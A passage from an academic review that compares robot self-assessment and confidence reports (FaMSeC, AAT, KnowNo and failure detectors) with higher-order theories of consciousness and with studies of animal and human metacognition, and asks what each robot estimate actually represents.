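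Better driving, by contrast, raised both trust ratings by at least one standard deviation. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) also found that a robot's successes and failures had the most influence on people's trust in it. One success raised trust quickly and one failure lowered it sharply. An apology afterwards made people feel better about the interaction, but only partly restored their belief that the robot was reliable.

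A report that works well need not raise average trust. If the dispatcher trusts the truck more on safe runs and less on dangerous ones, the changes may cancel out. Israelsen and colleagues found slightly higher trust in the group with both reports, and they interpret the small increase as a sign that expectations matched the truck's real abilities. This is weak evidence, since a small increase could also mean that most supervisors ignored the reports when they rated their trust. A better test would be to ask supervisors for a trust rating before each run and compare it with the truck's chance of success.

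### Studies with physical robots

There is less evidence from robots than the number of publications suggests. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *‘I’m Confident This Will End Poorly’*, report better performance, better choices of when to use automatic control, and increased trust. But a page on Conlon's website, *Evaluating the impacts of a priori robot competency assessments on human decision-making*, lists this paper and the one on the grid task as products of the same online experiment, so the two count as one piece of evidence. The experiment had 155 participants and involved no physical robot.

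Israelsen and colleagues also list *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* among the studies with human participants, but its first author was the only person who supervised the robot. That study leaves full studies with participants to future work.

Conlon has since run a study in which 21 people worked with a real ground robot. According to *Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission*, the robot explored an area and updated its confidence as it went, while the participants divided their attention between the robot and other tasks. Dividing attention this way is much closer to a supervisor's job, and a confidence report is most valuable to somebody who cannot watch the robot all the time. The project's page has no results, only a note that more information will follow.

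*How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) studies how people interpret a robot's success rate. In its online part, 101 people, most with little or no experience of robots, read a description of a task and information about the robot's performance, which could include the robot's own estimate of its success rate. Before watching the attempt, they rated how surprised they would be by a failure and whether they would let the robot do the task in their own home. These questions measure people's expectations rather than the decisions they would make with something at stake.

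None of these robot studies tests whether people learn to discount a robot that is always overconfident. Participants in the grid experiment had only about four tasks with reports, too few to discover that the labels were random. *Learning to Trust* (2026) describes a suitable design, again without a robot. Its 200 participants judged whether an AI's answer was right from the confidence it stated, which was standard, too high, too low or reversed, depending on the group. In a robot version, a supervisor could still make good decisions after learning that "90 per cent" from a certain truck meant about 60, but random reports would never become useful.

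### The words and their source

The experiments described here mostly measure the person's understanding, one of the stages that Norton and colleagues distinguish, through what people do after reading a message. In the grid experiment, participants read the same sentence about the robot's confidence whether its label was calculated or random, and they tended to follow both kinds of label. Because their behaviour depended on the wording, it cannot show how the software produced the label or whether the label described the robot or the craters.

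An experimenter could report the same simulation results to two groups, telling one "The robot has bad confidence" and the other "This map is dangerous for the robot". If the first group took control from the robot more often, that would be a good reason to phrase reports as statements about the robot.

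## What higher-order theories require, and how confidence is tested in animals and people

Two older debates also concern whether a judgment is about the world or about the one making it. Philosophers and neuroscientists who defend higher-order theories of consciousness have tried to specify which representations of oneself make an experience conscious. Comparative psychologists have argued for thirty years about whether an animal that declines a difficult test is judging the test or its own state of mind.

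### What the person has to represent

A first-order representation is about something in the world, such as a red apple. A higher-order representation is about another representation, as when someone thinks she is seeing a red apple. Higher-order theorists hold that a first-order representation can guide behaviour without conscious experience.

The basic argument for higher-order theories has two steps. If a person's mental state is conscious, she is aware of being in it. Being aware of something involves representing it, so a conscious state requires her to represent her own state. The argument works only if "aware" means the same thing in both steps, and a critic can reply that an experience involves awareness of itself in some weak sense that needs no further representation.

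David Rosenthal's higher-order thought theory makes the most demanding claim about what a person must represent to perceive something consciously. It holds that a perception is conscious if the person has a thought that she herself is in that state. *A heterodox defense of the actualist higher-order thought theory* gives the example "I, myself, am seeing red". This thought is about her seeing, not about the red thing, and it does not classify the seeing as conscious. *Higher-order theories of consciousness and what-it-is-like-ness* adds that the higher-order state must not seem to come from inference or observation. If a neurologist convinces a patient that he is seeing red by showing him a brain scan, the patient's new belief is about his own seeing, but it fails this requirement because he got it from the scan.

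Hakwan Lau's theory, perceptual reality monitoring, requires less. Activity in the brain's visual areas can come from an object in view, or from imagination, memory, expectation or random noise. Lau proposes that an automatic mechanism tells these sources apart, and that a perception becomes conscious when the mechanism classifies it as reliable. The mechanism only has to represent something like "this signal reflects the world as it is now", which doesn't require a thought containing "I".

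Michel and Lau add that the mechanism's output must reach a general system for forming beliefs and making decisions. They want to explain why conscious perception is hard to disbelieve. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal to someone who has measured them. In Stephen Fleming's closely related theory, a higher-order state signals the probability that the perceptual system contains a particular content.

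Higher-order theories share two claims, which Brown, Lau and LeDoux defend in *The Misunderstood Higher-Order Approach to Consciousness*. The first is that a first-order representation is not enough for conscious experience. The second is that a creature that is in no way aware of itself as being in a state does not experience that state consciously. These claims don't specify how the awareness works, and the theories differ on which state is the conscious one.

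| Version | What the higher-order state is about | Which state is conscious |
|---|---|---|
| Rosenthal | Oneself being in a particular mental state | The state that the thought is about |
| Lau | Which perceptual signals are reliable | The perception, jointly determined by both levels |
| Brown | A first-order representation | The higher-order state itself |

Critics often object that higher-order theories demand more sophistication for consciousness than infants and most animals have. Brown and colleagues reply that the thoughts and the "self" involved can be very simple. Awareness that an apple is present differs from the reflective awareness that I am the one seeing it now. For simple experiences, they require only a minimal, usually unconscious, registering of one's own state. They allow that animals, infants and even non-biological agents might be conscious, but think experiments cannot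 yet settle this.

### Objections and replies

The best evidence for a separate higher-order step comes from experiments in which experience seems to change while performance stays the same. In 2006, Lau and Passingham had people identify shapes that another image partly masked, then press a key to report whether they had seen the shape or guessed. People identified the shapes equally well in two of the masking conditions but reported seeing them more often in one than in the other. If the reports are accurate, identifying a shape correctly does not show whether the person consciously saw it.

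*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) sets out a well-known objection to the idea that a thought makes a perception conscious. If the thought must itself be conscious, it needs a further thought, and the series never ends. If the thought is unconscious, it must somehow give the perception a property that the thought itself lacks. Most higher-order theorists accept that the thought is unconscious, which stops the regress. Rosenthal can also deny that the thought gives the perception a property the thought lacks. On his theory, saying that a perception is conscious just means that it seems to the person that she is having it, and an unconscious thought can make it seem so.

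Higher-order theories face a harder problem when the higher-order state is wrong. Someone might see green but represent herself as seeing red, or represent herself as seeing red when she has no visual state at all. *Is Higher-Order Misrepresentation Empirically Plausible?* describes how theorists disagree about the second case. Some hold that the higher-order state is enough for an experience of red, so a person can consciously experience a perception she does not have. Others deny this and must then explain what the missing perception would have contributed.

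Brown and colleagues think people may sometimes misrepresent their own perceptions in ordinary vision. For example, colour processing is relatively poor at the edge of the visual field, yet the whole scene seems vividly coloured. The philosopher Ned Block responds that colour vision there is good if the experimenter enlarges the objects. Brown and colleagues reply that objects in ordinary life don't get larger at the edge of the visual field.

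*Higher-order theories of consciousness and what-it-is-like-ness* raises the more general doubt that a theory explaining how a person becomes aware of a state may still leave out what it is like to be in it. Lau answers that the system's ability to tell stimuli apart determines how they feel. On this view, the red of a tulip feels similar to the red of an apple because the two are hard to tell apart, and different from the green of a leaf because those two are easy to tell apart. A critic can accept all of this and still ask why being able to distinguish colours should feel like anything, so the answer will persuade mainly those who already expect a functional explanation of experience.

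Higher-order theorists also disagree about whether consciousness has a function. According to *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles*, Rosenthal thinks the consciousness of mental states is probably a by-product of other processes, while Lau thinks its function is reality monitoring. If Rosenthal is right, a test of useful behaviour could miss consciousness altogether, whereas Lau's view would at least give researchers a function to look for.

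### A checklist for artificial systems

Butlin, Long and colleagues turned several theories of consciousness into a list of indicators for AI systems in 2023. Four of them come from higher-order theories:

- HOT-1: the perception modules are generative, work partly from the top down, or are noisy.
- HOT-2: a metacognitive monitor separates reliable perceptual representations from noise.
- HOT-3: a general system for forming beliefs and choosing actions guides the agent, and it has a strong tendency to revise its beliefs to fit the monitor's output.
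- HOT-4: the perceptual code is sparse and smooth, so that it places similar qualities close together.

HOT-2 is the main requirement, and the others specify when it matters. HOT-1 is needed because a monitor has nothing to sort unless perceptual activity can come from more than one source. HOT-3 rules out a label that has no effect on what the system believes. If a program marks blurred camera frames as unreliable but the rest of the software treats marked and unmarked frames alike, the program might meet HOT-2, but the whole system would fail HOT-3. HOT-4 is much easier to meet, since all deep neural networks use smooth codes.

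These indicators follow Lau's and Fleming's theories, so a system could meet all four without having a thought of the kind Rosenthal requires. The list also includes an indicator from attention schema theory, which is a model that represents the system's current attention and helps control it. This model is higher-order in a broad sense, because it represents something the system is doing internally.

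Koch (2026), in *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness*, examines the 2025 version of the approach, which uses each indicator to adjust the probability that a system is conscious. If $C$ means that the system is conscious and $I$ that it has the indicator, then

$$\frac{P(C \mid I)}{P(\neg C \mid I)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\neg C)} \times \frac{P(I \mid C)}{P(I \mid \neg C)}$$

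Suppose an assessor starts with a probability of 1 per cent that a system is conscious, and thinks the indicator is five times as likely in a conscious system as in an unconscious one. Finding the indicator raises the odds from 1/99 to 5/99 and the probability to about 4.8 per cent. If the indicator were twenty times as likely, the probability would rise to about 17 per cent.

Koch objects that nobody can check which multiplier is right. Engineers can compare a delivery robot's forecasts with its arrivals, but there is no set of artificial systems known to be conscious or unconscious, so the probabilities may be reasonable but nobody can tell whether they are calibrated. Even if the indicators worked perfectly in people and animals, applying them to a machine would mean assuming that a monitor that goes with consciousness in a brain also does so in a computer, which might not be true.

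Koch proposes testing that assumption on intermediate systems, such as living neurons connected to a simulated environment. If an indicator behaved differently as the physical material changed, the case for applying it to computers would weaken. If it didn't, the assumption would have passed one test but could still be false.

The architectural part of the claim is easier to test. *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) describes an artificial agent with a "self-model", a component that re-represents the agent's internal state. The researchers disabled this component in agents whose actions did not depend entirely on it. Higher-order theory predicts that such an agent will perform its task as well as before but become worse at telling its correct decisions from its errors. The paper calls this pattern a double dissociation, but a double dissociation also requires the opposite case,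 in which damage elsewhere impairs task performance but not confidence judgments.

Even a perfect result could mean that the disabled component contained a higher-order representation or that it only measured how clear the input was. Disabling either kind should make confidence estimates worse if the component helps calculate them. *Meta-representations as representations of processes* identifies the underlying difficulty, which is that researchers who want to build a higher-order representation into an AI system first have to decide what would count as one.

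### Rosenthal's doubts about confidence

Many experimenters use confidence as a measure of consciousness. A person answers a question about a faint stimulus and then rates how sure she is. If her ratings tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, the experimenters infer that she perceived the stimulus consciously.

Rosenthal (2019), in *Consciousness and confidence*, argues that confidence is a less reliable test of consciousness than asking people what they experienced. His theory ties consciousness to subjective reports such as "I see red", which express a thought about the person's own state. Confidence is typically about what the person perceives, so being sure that an apple is red is an attitude to the apple. He argues that in unusual cases people have such confidence when their perception is wholly unconscious.

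In *Confidence Tracks Consciousness*, Morales and Lau accept that confidence and consciousness can occur separately, but defend confidence as a practical measure of consciousness. Rosenthal points out that people have distinct experiences at the edge of their vision without being confident about what is there. Morales and Lau reply that people's confidence depends on what they are asked. People are often unsure whether the thing is A or B but fairly sure that something is there.

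People with blindsight have damage to the visual cortex and deny seeing objects in part of the visual field, but can still guess the objects' features well above chance. Some "feel" that something moved but insist they did not see it. Rosenthal treats this feeling as a form of thinking, not perception. Morales and Lau answer that it may still be a conscious experience, even if unlike ordinary sight, and that it would presumably disappear if the person closed her eyes.

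Another of their cases is simpler and supports Rosenthal's side more strongly. Suppose a person knows that 70 per cent of the stimuli in an experiment are of type A. She could close her eyes, answer "A" every time and correctly report 70 per cent confidence. Her confidence would be calibrated without depending on what she saw. It would also be the same for right and wrong answers, so a measure of discriminability such as the AUC would show that it does not distinguish between them. Morales and Lau conclude that confidence is a good guide to experience only to the extent that experimenters can exclude such sources of confidence.

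They argue for using confidence anyway, mostly because it is easier to measure. People interpret "a brief glimpse" in different ways, and an experimenter cannot check whether the description is right. "I am 80 per cent likely to be correct" has a clear meaning and can be scored. In practice, the two questions usually produce similar results.

One exception that Rosenthal cites is a study by Li and colleagues, who recorded magnetic fields from the brain while people judged the tilt of a striped pattern. Activity related to seeing the pattern lasted from about 0.5 to 1.5 seconds after it disappeared, and activity related to confidence faded sooner. Morales and Lau object that people also performed better when they reported seeing the pattern, so the difference may reflect better perception instead of consciousness. They also note that Li and colleagues took the unusual step of asking people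 how sure they were of their report of having seen the pattern, not how sure they were of its tilt.

That makes Li's question a better match for higher-order theories than the usual question about the tilt, because confidence in "I saw it" has to be about the person's own perception, whereas confidence about the tilt can be about the pattern alone.

*Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation* (2026) objects to higher-order theories on the grounds that confidence is easy to produce. Animals and artificial neural networks both produce useful confidence signals, and in animals researchers have found these signals in circuits that support decision-making, rather than in the prefrontal areas that higher-order theorists usually invoke. Brown and colleagues reasonably reply that they never equated confidence with consciousness. But if confidence can occur without the higher-order state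 these theories require, an accurate confidence report is weak evidence for that state.

### Animals that decline a test

Comparative psychologists could not ask animals what they experienced, so they let them decline trials. In 1995, J. David Smith and colleagues trained a dolphin to press one paddle for a tone of 2,100 Hz and another for any tone from 1,200 to 2,099 Hz. A third paddle let it decline the trial. The dolphin rarely declined when the tone was clearly low, but often did when the tone was just below 2,100 Hz, where it made the most mistakes. *Uncertainty Monitoring and Metacognition by Animals*, a review of work with dolphins, monkeys and people, describes the results as among the closest known similarities between human and animal performance.

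However, the dolphin might simply have learned to press the third paddle whenever it heard a tone just below 2,100 Hz, because those tones often led to errors. This would not require it to monitor anything about itself.

Robert Hampton reduced this problem in 2001 by testing memory. Two rhesus monkeys saw an image and, after a delay, had to pick it out from several others. On some trials, they could decline the test and get a less preferred food. They had to choose before the test images appeared, so nothing on the screen showed how hard the test would be. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* reports that the monkeys forgot more as the delay grew and declined the test more often after long delays.

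The important comparison is between the monkeys' accuracy on tests they chose to take and on tests they could not decline. Suppose a monkey remembers the image on half the trials and otherwise guesses among four. On forced tests, it is right 50 + 12.5 = 62.5 per cent of the time. If it declines tests at random, it is right equally often on the ones it takes. If it declines exactly those for which it has forgotten the image, it gets all the others right. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* recounts that Hampton's monkeys were more accurate on chosen tests than on forced ones, though not perfect.

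*Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* extends the result to a different kind of memory. Six monkeys saw a list of images and were then asked to judge the order of two of them. They were least accurate when few images separated the two, and they declined those tests most often. Again, they did better on the tests they chose than on those they had to take.

Other researchers had monkeys bet after answering. In a study by Kornell, Son and Terrace, a monkey picked out the picture it remembered from among nine, then touched one of two icons. The "high confidence" icon brought a large reward for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, while the other always brought a small reward. The monkeys chose the high-confidence icon more often after right answers. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* also describes tests in which monkeys tended to decline the memory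 test when they had been shown no image to remember. A rule based only on the length of the delay could not produce that pattern.

### Carruthers's explanation from risk

These results rule out some explanations based on simple habits, but they do not show that the animals represent their own minds. Carruthers (2004), in *Monitoring without metacognition*, proposed an explanation in which the animals think, but only about the world. It assumes that beliefs and desires vary in strength.

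Suppose the dolphin believes to degree $p$ that the tone is low. A right answer is worth 1 fish, a mistake brings a delay as bad as losing 2 fish, and declining is worth nothing. The expected value of pressing "low" is

$$p - 2(1 - p) = 3p - 2$$

If $p$ is 0.9, the value is 0.7 and the dolphin should answer. If $p$ is 0.55, the value is −0.35 and pressing "high" would be even worse, so the dolphin should decline. To choose this way, it must estimate the tone and prefer fish to delays, but it doesn't need to represent its own uncertainty. Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, apply the same reasoning to such experiments generally and describe the animals' choices as first-order estimates of risk.

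Carruthers explains Hampton's monkeys in a similar way. A monkey can in effect ask itself, "What was on the screen?" It takes the test if an image comes to mind and declines if none does. The question is about the screen, although the monkey can answer it only from memory. Carruthers and Williams treat an animal's search for missing information as curiosity, in which the animal asks questions about its environment without needing to recognise its own ignorance.

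People's explanations do not settle the matter either. Someone who declines a trial may say, "I felt uncertain whether the dots were sparse or dense." Carruthers suggests that she is interpreting her own behaviour, and that she declined because of the same first-order process that could lead a monkey to decline.

Smith and colleagues reply that animals still decline difficult trials when declining earns no reward. This is a good answer to the idea that animals learn to like the third paddle because it brings food, but it does not answer Carruthers. In the calculation above, declining earned nothing and was still the best choice whenever $p$ was between one third and two thirds.

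Carruthers added a "gatekeeper" to explain very close choices. This mechanism holds back the strongest plan when a rival is nearly as strong, and starts a search for more information. Smith and colleagues' more damaging reply is that a mechanism that assesses the animal's own plans is already metacognitive. The gatekeeper responds to a relation between two of the animal's internal states, so the tone is no longer the only thing that matters.

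Carruthers can answer that responding to a state differs from representing it. A fuse responds to the current in a wire, but it contains no representation of the current that could be true or false. The experiments alone cannot settle the dispute, because both sides expect the animal to decline in the same cases. They disagree about how much a mechanism must do before it counts as representing the states it responds to.

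### Monitoring without concepts

Proust (2019) looks for a position between them. She distinguishes metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking, from metarepresentation, a representation about the content of another representation. An animal needs concepts of itself and of knowledge to think "I know that the tone was low". Proust argues that the prefix "meta" has led researchers to assume that all monitoring needs such concepts.

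An animal could instead use some feature of its own mental activity, such as how quickly an answer comes to mind. Quick answers are more likely to be right than slow ones, so a monkey could rely on a feeling of ease without any idea of what knowledge is. On this view, the animal monitors itself, as Smith argues, but need not think about its mind, as Carruthers argues.

The monitoring without concepts that Proust describes would not satisfy Rosenthal's theory of consciousness if the thought it calls for, "I, myself, am seeing red," requires a concept of seeing. It might satisfy Lau's theory, whose mechanism sorts perceptual signals without classifying them as mental states. But Lau's mechanism has to assess perception, while a feeling of ease about remembering an image concerns memory. A monkey could be good at monitoring its memory and poor at monitoring its perception, or the reverse.

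### Reading the evidence or inferring one's own decision

Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, formalize the dispute. In their model, a person judges whether dots on a screen are moving left ($d = -1$) or right ($d = 1$). Her brain receives a noisy signal $X_{act}$, and she answers "right" if the signal is above zero and "left" otherwise. Her confidence is the probability she assigns to having answered correctly. The paper compares three ways of calculating it.

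In the first-order model, the same signal determines both the answer and the confidence. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ and both directions are equally common, her confidence is

$$z = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2|X_{act}|/\sigma^2}}$$

With $\sigma = 1$, a signal of 0.5 makes her answer "right" with 73 per cent confidence, and a signal of 0.05 gives about 52 per cent. Her confidence cannot drop below 50 per cent, because any signal that favoured "left" would have made her answer "left". The model is a mathematical version of Carruthers's account of the dolphin, whose confidence is just the strength of its belief about the tone.

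In the postdecisional model, more evidence arrives after she answers. If the first signal is 0.5 and the second is −1.5, the total is −1 and her confidence in "right" falls to about 12 per cent. She detects her mistake only by learning more about the dots.

The second-order model treats the person as if she were judging someone else. One signal, $X_{act}$, produces the answer, and a separate but related signal, $X_{conf}$, informs the confidence. She cannot observe $X_{act}$ directly, so she infers what it probably was from her answer $a$ and her knowledge of how reliable the two signals are:

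$$P(d \mid X_{conf}, a) \propto P(d \mid X_{conf}) \times P(a \mid X_{conf}, d)$$

The last term is the probability that she would have given this answer if the dots were moving in direction $d$. Suppose both signals have a standard deviation of 1 and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. If $X_{conf}$ is 0, it favours neither direction, but her confidence in her answer is still about 72 per cent because her answers are usually right. If $X_{conf}$ is −1 and she answered "right", that signal alone would make her only 12 per cent confident. Taking her answer into account raises this to 35 per cent. She still thinks she probably made a mistake, but her answer is some evidence that the dots moved right.

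| Model | Confidence rises with clearer stimuli when right, falls when wrong | Detects errors | Own choice affects confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | Yes | No | No |
| Postdecisional | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second-order | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three models produce the same pattern in the first column, so sensible-looking confidence is not by itself a sign of self-knowledge. Only the last column separates the second-order model from both of the others.

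An experiment by Siedlecka and colleagues supports the prediction in that column. People solved anagrams and judged whether a word was the solution. Their confidence separated right from wrong judgments better when they reported it after deciding rather than before. The model also predicts lower confidence after a decision, and average confidence was lower, but not significantly. Fleming and colleagues used magnetic pulses to stimulate the brain area that prepares movements. When the stimulation conflicted with people's actions, they were less confident in their correct answers, although they answered just as accurately.

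The evidence is not conclusive. Kvam and colleagues also found that making a choice changed later confidence, but they proposed that this happens because the choice interferes with how people process further evidence. A person who gradually forgets what she saw might also use her answer as a reminder.

*Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* cites earlier work by the same researchers, in which different features of a stimulus explained how well people decided and how well they judged their decisions. Brain damage and temporary inactivation can also affect these two abilities differently. People with damage at the front of the prefrontal cortex can perform a visual task normally but judge their own accuracy poorly. Komura and colleagues used a drug to temporarily inactivate part of monkeys' pulvinar, a structure deep in the brain. The monkeys declined more trials,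 but their accuracy did not change. This would be surprising if a single belief strength determined both the choice and the decision to decline. Carruthers could say that the drug made the monkeys more averse to risk, and ruling that out would require varying the rewards.

Fleming and Daw do not claim that people always calculate confidence in the second-order way. When people do, the calculation is about one of their own internal states, unlike the first-order calculation. But the same equations describe one person judging another, so a person could fit the second-order model perfectly without thinking of the decision as their own, and so might not have what Rosenthal requires.

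### Tests to take from these debates

Each of these disputes supplies a test that somebody could apply to another system.

| Test | Result that favours self-monitoring | Remaining explanation in terms of the world |
|---|---|---|
| Compare chosen tests with forced ones | Better results on chosen tests of equal apparent difficulty | A stronger belief about the answer |
| Change the rewards but not the evidence | The system declines more or less often, but its confidence stays the same | Confidence may still be about the stimulus |
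| Ask for confidence after an error, with no new evidence | Confidence falls below 50 per cent | Late processing of the earlier evidence |
| Ask for confidence before or after a choice | Confidence separates right from wrong better afterwards | The choice changes how the system processes evidence |
| Disable the part that calculates confidence | Confidence gets worse but performance does not | That part may measure only the clarity of the input |
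| Produce the same perceptual content from an object, from imagination and from noise | The monitor labels the three differently, and the system's beliefs follow the label | The three signals may differ in strength |

The case of the person with closed eyes suggests a further test, because a judgment about the world and a judgment about one's own perception are right or wrong for different reasons. Suppose someone hears a tone through heavy static and thinks it is low. Whether she is right to say "The tone is probably low" depends on the tone, but "I can't hear this tone reliably" is true if she often makes mistakes in that much static, even if she is right that this tone is low.

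An experimenter can then change one of the listener's judgments without changing the other. If the listener learns that 90 per cent of the tones are low, she should become more confident that this one is low, but her rating of her own hearing should stay the same. If the experimenter adds static but keeps the proportion of low tones the same, her rating of her hearing should fall, even on trials where the proportion alone lets her answer with 90 per cent confidence. If a system reports only one number, and that number rises in the first case and hardly changes in the second, the system is estimating the tone rather than its own hearing.

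## What each kind of robot estimate represents

A robot's confidence figure may fall because a bridge has closed, because its software plans badly or because its camera has become unreliable. Five questions help to work out which of these things the figure is about:

1. Does the estimate change when only the agent changes, and when only the world changes?
2. Does it show which of the two is at fault?
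3. Could an outside evaluator compute the same value?
4. Is its subject one of the system's current perceptions, beliefs or predictions?
5. Does it change how the robot treats its own perceptions, or does it only go to a supervisor?

The developers of these systems do not classify them this way, so the answers are inferences from how each system works.

Anyone with a copy of the software can reproduce its output, so the third question is useful only if it is about what information the evaluator would need. A map and a description of the truck might be enough, or the evaluator might also need a record of the software's internal activity. An estimate can use internal records without being about them. For example, a doctor's prediction of whether a runner will finish a marathon is about the race, even if it is based on the runner's heart rate.

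Asking what would make the estimate false helps answer the fourth question. "The truck will arrive" is false if the gang captures the truck, but "This image is too blurred to show where the gang is" can be true even if the truck arrives safely.

### Forecasts, plans and models

Outcome assessment estimates how the delivery will turn out. Its score changes if either the map or the policy changes, so a low score doesn't show which of them caused it. An evaluator with the same model, policy and standard could run the same simulations.

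This is less obvious when the sensors leave the gang's position uncertain. Each simulated run then starts from a position drawn from the software's belief about where the gang is, but the simulations don't check whether that belief is justified. If a faulty sensor leads the software to assign an 80 per cent probability to the gang being north of the river, when the evidence justifies only 50 per cent, too many runs will start with the gang there. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that FaMSeC takes perception for granted, and that its scores would not account for the limits of the perception behind such beliefs.

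They also chose not to feed the scores back into the robot's behaviour. They mention one early exception, in which researchers used outcome assessments to adapt the training of simulated lunar rovers. This affects what a rover practises, but not how much it relies on its sensor data.

Solver quality is an ability-directed estimate because it is about how well the truck's software plans. Changing only the search depth or only the map changes the estimate. It can also change when the truck and the city stay the same, if the engineers replace the trusted solver used as the reference. A low score indicates a fault in the planning, at least compared with that reference.

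The score for a plan represents what the plan achieves, not the plan itself, because the calculation compares only the rewards that two solvers' policies earn. Two very different plans with the same distribution of rewards get the same score. The score is therefore not state-directed, even though a plan is arguably an internal state, like a person's intention.

Model validity comes closer to being state-directed. The truck's model contains its standing beliefs about the roads and the gang, and a low score would mean those beliefs fit the evidence badly. A person makes a similar judgment when she realises that her mental map of a town is out of date. The part of this factor that FaMSeC's developers have used is the surprise index, which compares a current prediction with an observation.

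The surprise index does not identify the cause of a mismatch between prediction and observation. If the model predicts that the truck is 10 km along the road and the sensor reads 8 km, traffic may have slowed the truck, the model may be wrong or the sensor may be faulty. The robot that reassesses itself after a surprise treats the sensor reading as correct, because it starts the new simulations from the observed position. The mechanism in Lau's theory of consciousness would sometimes have to classify the observation as noise instead.

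### Checks on sensors and predictions

Cao and colleagues group the navigation robot's alignment checkers by what they check, including its sensors, its actuators, its environment and the outputs of its own programs. An individual reading can therefore help locate a fault. For example, a high reading for camera noise points to the camera, and a violation of the assumption that obstacles stay still points to the surroundings. AAT's final probability of success does not show where the fault is.

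Some of these readings assess the robot's current perceptions, and the best example is the checker that compares successive maps. Walls don't move, so if a wall shifts by a metre between two maps, at least one of the maps is wrong. The checker assesses the robot's representation of the wall, so its result can be correct whether or not the robot reaches the charger. But AAT uses the readings only for its forecast, and the planner continues to use the latest map, however unreliable the checker shows it to be.

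The second-level assessment, by definition, assesses AAT's current prediction. It can also change when only the agent changes. If engineers deleted half of the past trials that AAT uses for comparison, the nearest matches would tend to be further away, so the second-level estimate would probably fall, even though the robot's wheels, its camera and the maze stayed the same. To reproduce the estimate, an evaluator would need AAT's past trials and current output, not just a description of the maze.

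### Descriptions, detectors and requests for help

An explicit self-description changes if the robot loses its gripper, but not if somebody clutters the table. It can show that the robot lacks something a task requires. The manufacturer could write the same description without switching the robot on.

Guarino and colleagues deliberately keep current observations out of their robot's file, which describes only the robot's lasting features, and store them in a separate map. In a test, the map included all 12 objects in the scene but listed one twice, a mistake that the file could not have revealed.

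The entries marked "unknown" are a harder case. The file records that the robot cannot confirm whether it is still holding an object, which is a fact about what the robot can perceive. But the entry describes a permanent limitation rather than assessing a current perception, and the language model learns about it by reading the file. If an engineer substituted another robot's file, the model would begin planning with that robot's limitations. Under Rosenthal's theory, this resembles the patient who learns from a brain scan that he is seeing red.

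Failure detectors differ in what their estimates are about as well as in the data they use. SAFE and VLA-TuG use a network's internal activity, but they predict whether the task will fail. Cao and colleagues describe a detector by Daftry's group that makes a similar prediction from the robot's sensory input, using a model independent of the robot's own system. PaRCE instead estimates whether the label on the current image is correct. Its familiarity score is especially clearly about the system, because a picture of a pavilion is unfamiliar only relative to the images used for training.

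KnowNo asks for help based on its planner's probabilities, but those probabilities are about which drink the person wants. Carruthers's account of the dolphin fits this case well, because the system can decline to choose without representing its own uncertainty.

A competence-aware car's preferred level of autonomy can change when the passenger changes, even if everything else stays the same. An evaluator could compute this level from a log of the passenger's responses and the costs. The estimate affects who drives, but not the car's model of the road.

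| Estimate | Changes with agent alone / world alone? | Locates the fault? | What an outside evaluator needs | Is its subject a current internal state? | Effect on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome assessment | Yes / yes | No | Model, policy and standard | No | None, goes to a supervisor |
| Solver quality | Yes / yes | Only in the planning | Rewards from both solvers | No | None, goes to a supervisor |
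| Model validity (surprise index) | Yes / yes | No | Prediction and observation | Partly | Triggers a new forecast |
| AAT's sensor checkers | Yes / yes | Yes | Camera images and maps | Yes, perceptions | None beyond the forecast |
| Second-level assessment | Yes / yes | No | AAT's past trials and output | Yes, a prediction | None |
| Explicit self-description | Yes / no | Only in the robot | Specifications | No | Changes its plans |
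| SAFE and VLA-TuG | Yes / yes | No | Internal activity | No | Can pause the robot |
| PaRCE | Yes / yes | No | Image and trained networks | Yes, a perception | None in the tests |
| Help requests (KnowNo) | Yes / yes | No | Action probabilities | No, the user's wishes | Makes it ask |
| Competence-aware systems | Yes / yes, and with the person | No | Responses and costs | No | Changes its level of autonomy |

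Several of these estimates change what the robot does next, but none changes how much it relies on its own perceptions. A car, for example, can hand over control or ask a question without revising its beliefs about the road.

### The robot as one more cause

One interpretation is that all these estimates are predictions about outcomes, in which the robot is simply one of the causes. If $a$ stands for the condition of the agent and $w$ for the condition of the world, the chance of success is

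$$P(\text{success}) = \sum_{a,w} P(\text{success} \mid a, w)\,P(a, w)$$

Suppose the truck's planning software works properly with probability 0.9, the road is clear with probability 0.8, and the truck arrives if and only if both conditions hold. If the conditions are independent, the chance of arrival is 0.72. Nothing in this calculation identifies the software as part of the system doing the calculating. The result would be the same if the two probabilities described two roads or a different truck.

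The field's definitions and tests support this view, since they mostly concern whether the robot succeeds. On this interpretation, "I am 80 per cent confident" and "The truck has an 80 per cent chance" differ only in grammar.

This is true of outcome assessment, AAT's final probability, and the detectors that forecast task failure. It is not true of solver quality, which can be 1 on a delivery that is certain to fail, as long as the trusted solver would fail in the same way. It is also not true of a description that gives the length of the robot's arm regardless of the task.

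Solver quality compares the results of two programs on the same road, changing only the planner, which is how one would measure the planner's ability. One could still call this an estimate of outcomes, either because it compares results or because having an ability just means producing certain outcomes in certain conditions. That is a reasonable view of abilities, but even on that view, some estimates are about what this particular software can do.

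### Abilities are not mental states

A higher-order theory requires a robot to represent its own perceptions or thoughts, and an estimate can be about the robot without representing either. A weightlifter who knows that she can lift 100 kg represents herself, but not any of her perceptions or thoughts. A robot could likewise have a complete and accurate list of its abilities without meeting the theory's requirement.

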